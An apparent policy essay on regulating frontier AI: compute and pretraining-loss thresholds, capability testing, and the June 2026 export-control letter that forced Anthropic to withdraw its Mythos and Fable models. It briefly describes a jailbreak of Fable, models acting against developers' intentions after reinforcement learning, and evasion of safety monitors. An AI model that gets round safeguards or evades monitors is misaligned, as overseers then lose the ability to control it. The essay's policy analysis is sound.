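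California's SB 53 uses 10^26 as a definition instead of a presumption, so a model below that line is not a frontier model, however capable it is. A developer that releases a frontier model must publish a report about it, and a large developer must also follow its published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number, as did Biden's reporting order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

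None of these thresholds triggers a licensing requirement, and a legislator should hesitate before copying one into a licensing law. If a disclosure law covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer writes an unnecessary report, but the same mistake in a training approval law could delay a training run by months.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula covers pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model now writes much of its own training material, which takes about 2N operations per token in addition to those needed to learn from it. If the smaller model writes and learns from 2 trillion tokens, that adds roughly 8 x (10^11) x (2 x 10^12), or 1.6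 x 10^24, operations. This brings its total to 1.06 x 10^25, just above the European threshold.

The laws account for training after the original run better than the formula does. SB 53 adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total, and the EU also counts work done to improve a model before release. But a model doesn't learn equally from each operation across these stages. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from pretraining, though that information can still be very valuable. Two models with the same total compute may therefore have very different abilities, depending on how their developers divided it between stages.

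Distillation is harder to regulate. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that it picks up many of the large model's abilities with far less compute. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens, using about 10^24 operations, and a model a tenth of its size learns from them using another 3 x 10^23. The small model has used about 1% of the larger one's training compute and is below both thresholds. The EU counts the compute used to generate training data, but this does little to bring distilled models over its threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 addressed distillation directly, by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

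A developer can also devote compute to a model after training, when people use it. The model can reason at greater length, or try a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if the developer uses enough extra compute when the model runs. The European and American thresholds don't count this extra compute. Ansari still thinks compute thresholds are useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but not as a complete system of regulation.

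Adding the computation used to run a model to its training total would not easily fix this. The developer doesn't know beforehand how much computation customers will have the model use per answer, and the total would grow with the model's popularity, so a harmless model with many users would eventually exceed any threshold.

### Anthropic's models and the 10^26 line

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training. Some of these set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outsiders had assumed much higher figures. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, backslashN writes that the total includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably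 less.

So a licensing law that required approval for each model above 10^26 would have missed most of that year's Claude releases. California's disclosure law has the same gap, but its exact effect depends on who counts as a frontier developer.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started training one. Anthropic's revenue is well above the minimum for a large frontier developer, so the stricter duties apply to it if even one of its models exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations. Kaplan's statement is consistent with that, since he said "most". One commenter in the LessWrong discussion guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold. Anthropic would also be covered as soon as it began a training run that it intended to take past 10^26, and the definition has no expiry date.

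But keeping a developer covered does little to bring its smaller models under the law. The developer must publish a report when it releases a frontier model, and its safety framework must address frontier models. The law also defines "catastrophic risk" and reportable safety incidents by reference to frontier models. If a Claude model below the threshold helped someone attack a hospital network, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report it, even if another model still made Anthropic a large frontier developer.

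The result could change if the smaller model came from a larger one. If Anthropic fine-tuned a frontier model, the original run would count towards the total and the new version would be covered. If it distilled the frontier model into a small one, the law seems to count only the small model's own training. A court might disagree, because the law doesn't mention distillation.

The European threshold is less affected. A model that used 5 x 10^25 operations would be below California's threshold but at five times Europe's. Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so some Claude models might be below both thresholds, in which case the Commission would have to designate them on other grounds.

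Legislators could respond by lowering the threshold, but at 10^25 operations the law would also cover models that were no longer near the frontier, and more of them each year as chips became cheaper. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. The LessWrong commenter guesses that recent improvements have cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. If so, a model that once took 3 x 10^26 operations would now take only 10^26. A fixed threshold can therefore become too strict for older kinds of model even as it misses newer ones that are just as capable.

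Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to replace the measure a threshold uses as well as update the number. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, a state department will recommend changes each year, but the legislature has to adopt them. A law could also use the compute threshold to identify developers and then cover all their most capable models. If Anthropic trained one model above 10^26 operations, for example, its smaller ones would also come under the rules. This is close to the entity-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

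### Limits based on pretraining loss

Two weeks before Kaplan's disclosure, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), suggested measuring what a model has learned instead of how much computing it used. It proposed a shared standard based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then averages the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity.

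OpenAI also published its own figures, in which GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and more recent models below 0.8 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning.

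This would be a voluntary commitment, but a state could make the same limit a condition of training approval. Loss has some advantages over compute. A developer can predict the loss from smaller experiments and watch it fall during the run, and so can stop before reaching the limit. A better pretraining method doesn't get around the limit, because any method that improves prediction lowers the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks loss is a better guide than compute alone because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

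Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data but raised three objections to a limit based on loss. The most serious is that loss doesn't include the effects of reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

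| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital cautions that the scores came from tests with different set-ups, so small differences may not mean much. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to attribute to the set-ups.

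Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model built never to use the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any Z in the test, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be very capable. An auditor would notice this trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out any abilities the developer has hidden. Even then, it may be unclear whether a developer changed its methods to cheat or because the new ones work better.

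The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. If he is right, a badly designed limit could fail to stop some models and make the remaining ones more dangerous.

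Loss is also hard to compare across developers because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one developer's system splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,600, the average losses are 1.0 and 0.75, and the second model looks much more advanced. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any shared limit. A regulator could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens and testing every model on the same secret text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a dataset fairly easily.

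A limit on loss would still leave a gap for reinforcement learning. Ivanov tried to measure the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models with published weights. Among those that reason before answering, capability scores at a fixed loss rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. The figure may not apply to the leading closed models, especially if a limit drove their developers to put all their effort into later training.

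The relationship between loss and capability isn't stable either. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although its models became much more capable. The opposite seems to have happened in 2026. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025, without an equal acceleration in measured capabilities.

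Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support Pachocki's proposal, because it would slow development and give developers a standard to improve on. But they worry that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in place, then advance very quickly once it was relaxed or someone broke it, so they would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods too. That might work as an agreement between companies, but a state would find it much harder to enforce because it would have to police ideas as well as large computations.

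### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. A law might require approval, or forbid release, if a model can give a person with basic technical training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Developers already use such thresholds in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test whether a model reaches one. Testers have novices simulate the main steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

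A capability threshold can catch a dangerous model however its developer made it, including one trained by distillation or reinforcement learning. It can also clear a large model that is harmless. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and a capability threshold would address that objection.

Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a regulator deciding whether to allow a training run would have to rely on a forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well AI agents will do on tests. Some work directly from training compute or release date, and others first predict a general measure of ability. Methods like these could help a regulator decide which planned runs to look at, but a forecast would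 be weak grounds for forbidding one, because the developer could argue in court that its model might not follow the trend.

A regulator could judge a model's abilities more directly by approving its training run in stages. The developer would train up to an agreed point, test the saved copy and get permission to continue. This would catch some dangers early, but the later stages often add the abilities that matter most. A model might pass every test during pretraining and then fail after a few weeks of reinforcement learning.

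The final test also has to come before the developer starts using the model internally. According to Faisal, Amodei has proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training before using a model that advances the frontier for their own AI research. A law could impose the same delay and require the final test to take place during it.

Turning test results into a legal finding is hard. Suppose a law bans the release of any model that raises novices' success rate by more than 10 percentage points. Testers recruit 200 people and give half of them the model. Twenty-two people with the model succeed, compared with 10 without it. The measured increase of 12 points is over the limit, but with groups this small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 points. The regulator could recruit more people, but that takes time and money, and a developer could still object that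 the simulation was too easy or the volunteers too skilled.

For this reason, it makes sense to use the two kinds of threshold at different stages. A compute threshold can determine when a developer must notify the state and have its model tested, and it can be set low enough to account for better algorithms and distillation, which reduce the compute a capable model needs. A capability threshold can then determine whether the developer may use or release the model. A small developer that crossed the compute threshold by accident would have to pay for some tests, but it wouldn't lose the model.

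### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

A compute threshold leaves little room for judgement once officials have reliable records. With a capability threshold, someone has to choose the tests, judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and interpret borderline results. The developer knows the model best but has the most to gain from a good result. Pachocki's proposal doesn't name anyone to settle disputes, and Larsen and colleagues support it on the condition that a reasonable third party settles them.

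Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade safety monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research, instead of setting a single limit on loss. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the figures, because outsiders can't otherwise examine unreleased models.

METR has already tried something like this for the last of Kaplan's measures. It had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. Much of this evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

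Anthropic may have had a good reason. But a regulator couldn't use evidence that the developer was able to withhold to justify banning a model. An outside tester who works by agreement can warn the public, but an official who decides whether a developer may release its model needs a legal right to the evidence and a way to show it to a judge without publishing it.

Legislators can name the harms they want to prevent, since that is a political choice. An expert agency can write specific tests for those harms and publish the pass marks before developers start training, and independent testers can run the tests. The agency should then make the decision itself and give its reasons, so that the developer knows whom to challenge. If the testers' verdict were final, a private organisation would hold a power that voters and courts could hardly control.

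The law also has to specify whether the developer or the agency bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the novice test gives a plausible range of 2 to 22 points and the limit is 10. The agency can refuse approval if the developer must show that its model is below the limit, but the developer can go ahead if the agency must show that the model is above it.

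## Finding legal authority to block or withdraw a model

An agency can block a model only if a law gives it that power. No American statute requires developers to get permission before they train or release an AI model. But in June 2026 the US government used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Congress wrote that law to control what foreigners can obtain from the United States.

### The executive order and the June letter

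On 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Officials had been worried since April, when Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer that took part in the framework could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and would choose those partners together with officials.

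The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing requirement. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one through the order, because it cites no statute that would support it. A president can tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, but can't give them new powers over private companies. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have, so the Commerce Department could still use export law.

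On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his central demand that, until further notice, Anthropic get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person". The term included people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, among them some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

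This was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item and takes effect immediately, without public notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

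### What each side says happened

The dispute began after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak (a way to get round a model's safeguards) for Fable. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' frontier models.

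David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, gave the administration's side, writing that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In his letter, Lutnick gave a more specific legal reason, citing a risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports.

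Anthropic describes a much more abrupt demand. A source at the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch.

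The two accounts are compatible on the main events. There was a jailbreak, officials wanted Fable offline, and Anthropic didn't agree until it received a legal order. They differ on how dangerous the jailbreak was. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. But a technique that finds minor flaws in a demonstration might find serious ones when a skilled attacker uses it, and officials may have had intelligence they couldn't share. Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence that would settle the disagreement.

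### Whether using a model is an export

The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation, 15 CFR 744.22, which covers items that might reach foreign military intelligence. The other is a statute, 50 USC 4817, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. To defend the letter in court, the government would probably have had to establish four things:

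- Export law covers the models.
- A foreigner who uses a model remotely receives an export.
- The danger justified a restriction on foreigners from every country.
- The department followed the right procedure.

Export law covers technology as well as goods, and defines technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use something. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a model's weights fit this definition best. The Biden administration added some model weights to the list of controlled items in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Lutnick's letter went further by treating the whole model as the controlled item, but he didn't say which other product the model was needed to develop or use.

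Remote use is harder to fit into the law. When a Canadian engineer in Toronto asks Fable to repair a program, the weights stay on the company's servers and the engineer receives only an answer. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

If the engineer works in Boston instead, nothing crosses a border, but the rule on deemed exports might apply. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on whether answering a question "releases" the technology inside the model.

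Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable probably isn't an export. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, source code or design. The department also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on them since. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The vote suggests that members thought the department lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

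The government could answer that remote use can gradually reveal a model. A rival that collects enough answers can train its own model on them, which is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, but the rule on deemed exports still excludes object code. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so it would be a better reason to limit bulk access than to cut off one engineer.

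Rozenshtein considered another theory, in which the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. If Fable wrote a working program for a cyberattack, the program might count as controlled technology, and the user would certainly have received it. He thought this could justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop such answers, which was the fact in dispute. But he was writing before the letter became public. The later Harvard essay points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no type of answer.

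Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard essay calls the order's backing "novel and uncertain". Their positions are closer than those phrases suggest, because both analyses cast doubt on treating remote use as an export but accept that access to the weights probably is one. A restriction on the weights alone would have been much easier to defend. It would have left every customer's access intact but shut out some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

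Even if remote use is an export, the regulation on military intelligence covers particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela but not Canada. The government might argue that a Chinese agent could use an account in any country, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern. But the firm finds no precedent for turning that concern into a licence requirement for every foreigner.

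The emerging-technology statute has no such list of countries, and it expressly mentions telling a company that it needs a licence as one kind of interim control, which is probably the best textual support for the letter. But the statute also sets out an interagency process for identifying emerging technologies, with public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later testified that the letter had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed one. He may be right about is-informed letters in general, but that doesn't show that the department can use this statute before anyone has identified the technology.

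Officials could instead have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict many dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Treasury sanctions under that law already cover some cloud services for Russia. But the act bars restrictions on "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers might qualify. Overall, the government had a reasonable legal case for controlling the weights but a weak one for cutting off ordinary users.

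### How the control ended without a ruling

Anthropic obeyed within hours, although it disagreed with the order. Defying the letter would have put the company and its officers at risk of prosecution, and a lawsuit could have taken months. A threat with doubtful legal backing can work if the company isn't willing to test it, like a successful bluff in Nozick's account of coercion.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued instead. It filed the case in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the general statute for challenging federal agencies. Challengers therefore usually have to show that officials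 exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they decided badly.

The government relaxed the control before any judge could rule on it. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos without a licence, but he left the restriction on Fable in place. He lifted all the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Legion then dropped its case, as its law firm reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court has ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export, so the department can make the same argument again.

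The same law firm's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the concessions Anthropic made to get the control lifted. The company promised to look for and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with officials on standards for future releases. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and government testers called its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

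Anthropic improved a safeguard and agreed to more government testing within 18 days, which is fairly good evidence that a state can get quick results by coercion. The episode does little to show that the public became safer. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws, attackers could have used those models throughout. Meanwhile, companies that used Mythos to defend their networks lost it for two weeks or more.

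### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it launched the model that day for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said it had limited the launch at the government's request, and Sam Altman called the change "bad news" when he announced it. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats this as the moment when government approval of new releases became a formal practice.

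OpenAI described a request, not an order, so nothing suggests that an earlier public launch would have been illegal. But it made the decision two weeks after its main rival lost two models. Executive Order 14409 had outlined this kind of launch, with early access for selected partners. It didn't specify how long the early access should last or how officials should decide when the model could be released to the public.

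The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Adam Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A small developer about to finish a powerful model may not know whether officials expect it to come forward.

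### Whether the result is a licensing system

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, argues that the administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. He finds that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. His organisation is a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump, but Republicans have made some of the same complaints. Two were among the House members who questioned Lutnick's letter and asked what standards other developers should expect to meet.

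Defenders of the administration's approach can point out that the framework remains voluntary and that Lutnick lifted the only compulsory control within three weeks. Sacks presented that control as a reluctant response to one company's refusal to fix a dangerous flaw. Kessler told the House that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He expected more rules to follow, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Defenders can also argue that Congress has passed no law for such emergencies, so a government that believed a public model could help foreign hackers had to act quickly with whatever power it could find. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

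Kessler's testimony, however, makes it hard to call the system voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned that a voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't follow the order's process. His reply was a threat in Nozick's sense, and the Anthropic letter makes it credible.

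The June letter imposed a licence requirement on foreign access to two models. Developers of other models face less definite pressure to seek approval. A developer that releases a model without asking breaks no known law, and a court might protect it if the department retaliated with another letter. But it has no standards to read before it asks, as it would in a proper licensing system. Critics are right that developers now feel they need approval, but "licensing" may make the arrangement sound more orderly than it is.

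The threat also depends on the developer keeping its weights private, because export law gives the department little power over a company that publishes them. Export law does not cover an ordinary training run in an American data centre, because nothing leaves the country. At most, officials could use the rule on deemed exports to deny foreign engineers access to the weights.

Among existing laws, the Defense Production Act comes closest to covering training. LawAI suggests officials could in theory use it to steer scarce chips towards companies that met certain conditions, or order other companies to prioritise different work over dangerous models. But presidents have used the act mainly to increase production, and none has used its power to allocate materials since the end of the Cold War. LawAI concludes that a full licensing system would need new legislation.

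### Powers in the federal bills

Several bills in Congress would give officials clearer powers. They differ in what a developer would have to do and when:

| Bill | Main powers | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025)** | Compulsory federal testing | Before release |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Published safety frameworks, audits and outside assessments | From the first frontier training run, as continuing duties |
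| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Shutdown orders from the Department of Homeland Security | In certain emergencies |
| **MONITOR Act** | Government approval | Before release |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Government testing and emergency halting orders | Before internal use, before release and in emergencies |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Permits for advanced development | Before training |

Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. Of the six, only the superintelligence bill would clearly require government permission for training. The bill from Hawley and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal would let a developer train a model and use it internally without passing the tests. The SAFE AI Act would close most of that gap, but the developer could still finish the training run before any test.

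In July, Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans who had questioned Lutnick's letter, introduced a bill that takes a different approach, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would have to cover decisions about internal use as well as release, and an independent auditor would check compliance every year.

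Outside verifiers would also assess the models of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence if the models they had passed turned out to be unsafe. The developers' own duties would be planning, disclosure and audits.

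Like California's law, the bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, so it can miss capable models that took fewer. It would let an official raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover more efficient models.

The kill-switch bill is the closest to what Lutnick did in June. Such an emergency power is easier to justify to industry than general licensing, because developers could release most models without waiting. It also requires the government to notice the danger and act before the harm is done. The power suits a hosted model with a newly discovered jailbreak, but it would do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

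### Free speech and approval laws

A new statute would remove the objection that Congress never gave officials the power to block models, but it could still conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, where the government stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. If training or releasing a model counts as speech, a law that requires approval beforehand is a prior restraint.

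The most relevant case concerned Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as a graduate student and wanted to publish in the 1990s. The government treated it as a munition, so he needed a licence to export it. Bernstein sued, and a district court agreed that his source code was speech. A panel of appeal judges reached a similar conclusion about source code, which programmers read and discuss, but did not extend it to object code, which only instructs a machine. The appeal court later withdrew that opinion and the government relaxed its rules, so the case is not binding precedent.

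Mark and Scher (2025) infer in *Governing AI R&D* that courts would probably protect the algorithms behind a model as speech, but not its weights. Weights resemble object code in that nobody can learn what their author thinks by reading them. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model. On that reasoning, a requirement for training approval should be easier to defend than a ban on release, because a training run communicates nothing to anyone. An order to switch off a public chatbot, by contrast, interrupts the reading and writing of millions of people.

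Even a licensing law that restricts speech can be upheld if it has the right safeguards. Maryland once required cinemas to get films approved before showing them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. In other cases the court has required licensing officials to follow definite standards. Mark and Scher think an approval system for AI could meet such requirements. The June letter would have had trouble meeting them, because it set no criteria or time limit and provided no prompt judicial review.

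*Freedman* also limits who can bear the burden of proof when test results are unclear. Legislators may want the developer to prove that its model is safe, as a drug company must. If a court decided that releasing a model was speech, that rule would be at serious risk, and an agency whose test put a model somewhere between 2 and 22 points, against a limit of 10, might have to allow the release. A careful statute would shift the burden to the agency if a court struck down the rule.

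The Constitution gives much stronger protection to research. Some supporters of limits on AI want the state to control discoveries that make training more efficient. Mark and Scher consider a system for classifying AI research as secret, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act's treatment of nuclear science. They expect courts to presume the system unconstitutional unless the government can show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government could rarely show this for a paper on faster training, because several further steps would separate publication from any disaster.

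### Writing rules quickly enough

Congress can't put every test into a statute, so it would have to let an agency fill in the details. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it refused to let the environmental regulator use a general power over pollution to shift the country's electricity away from coal. A court could likewise object if an agency based a licensing system for frontier AI on a vague phrase in an older law. Legislators can avoid this by explicitly authorising the agency to refuse or withdraw a model and specifying the grounds for doing so.

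An agency with clear authority still has to write its rules. It normally publishes a draft, invites comments, answers the important ones and issues a final version, which often takes more than a year. Mark and Scher regard this as the biggest obstacle to approval laws, because models change faster than the rules can. The government shut Fable down after it had been public for three days, but the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the main rules. Any change to its thresholds would not take effect for at least another 180 days.

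Congress could speed this up by writing the first set of tests into the statute or by letting the agency issue temporary rules and take comments afterwards. It could also exempt the agency from the usual procedure, as it has largely done for export controls. That exemption allowed Lutnick to act in an afternoon, but it also prevented anyone outside the government from challenging his evidence first. Temporary rules with a fixed expiry date seem a better compromise, since an agency that wanted to keep them would have to defend them in public.

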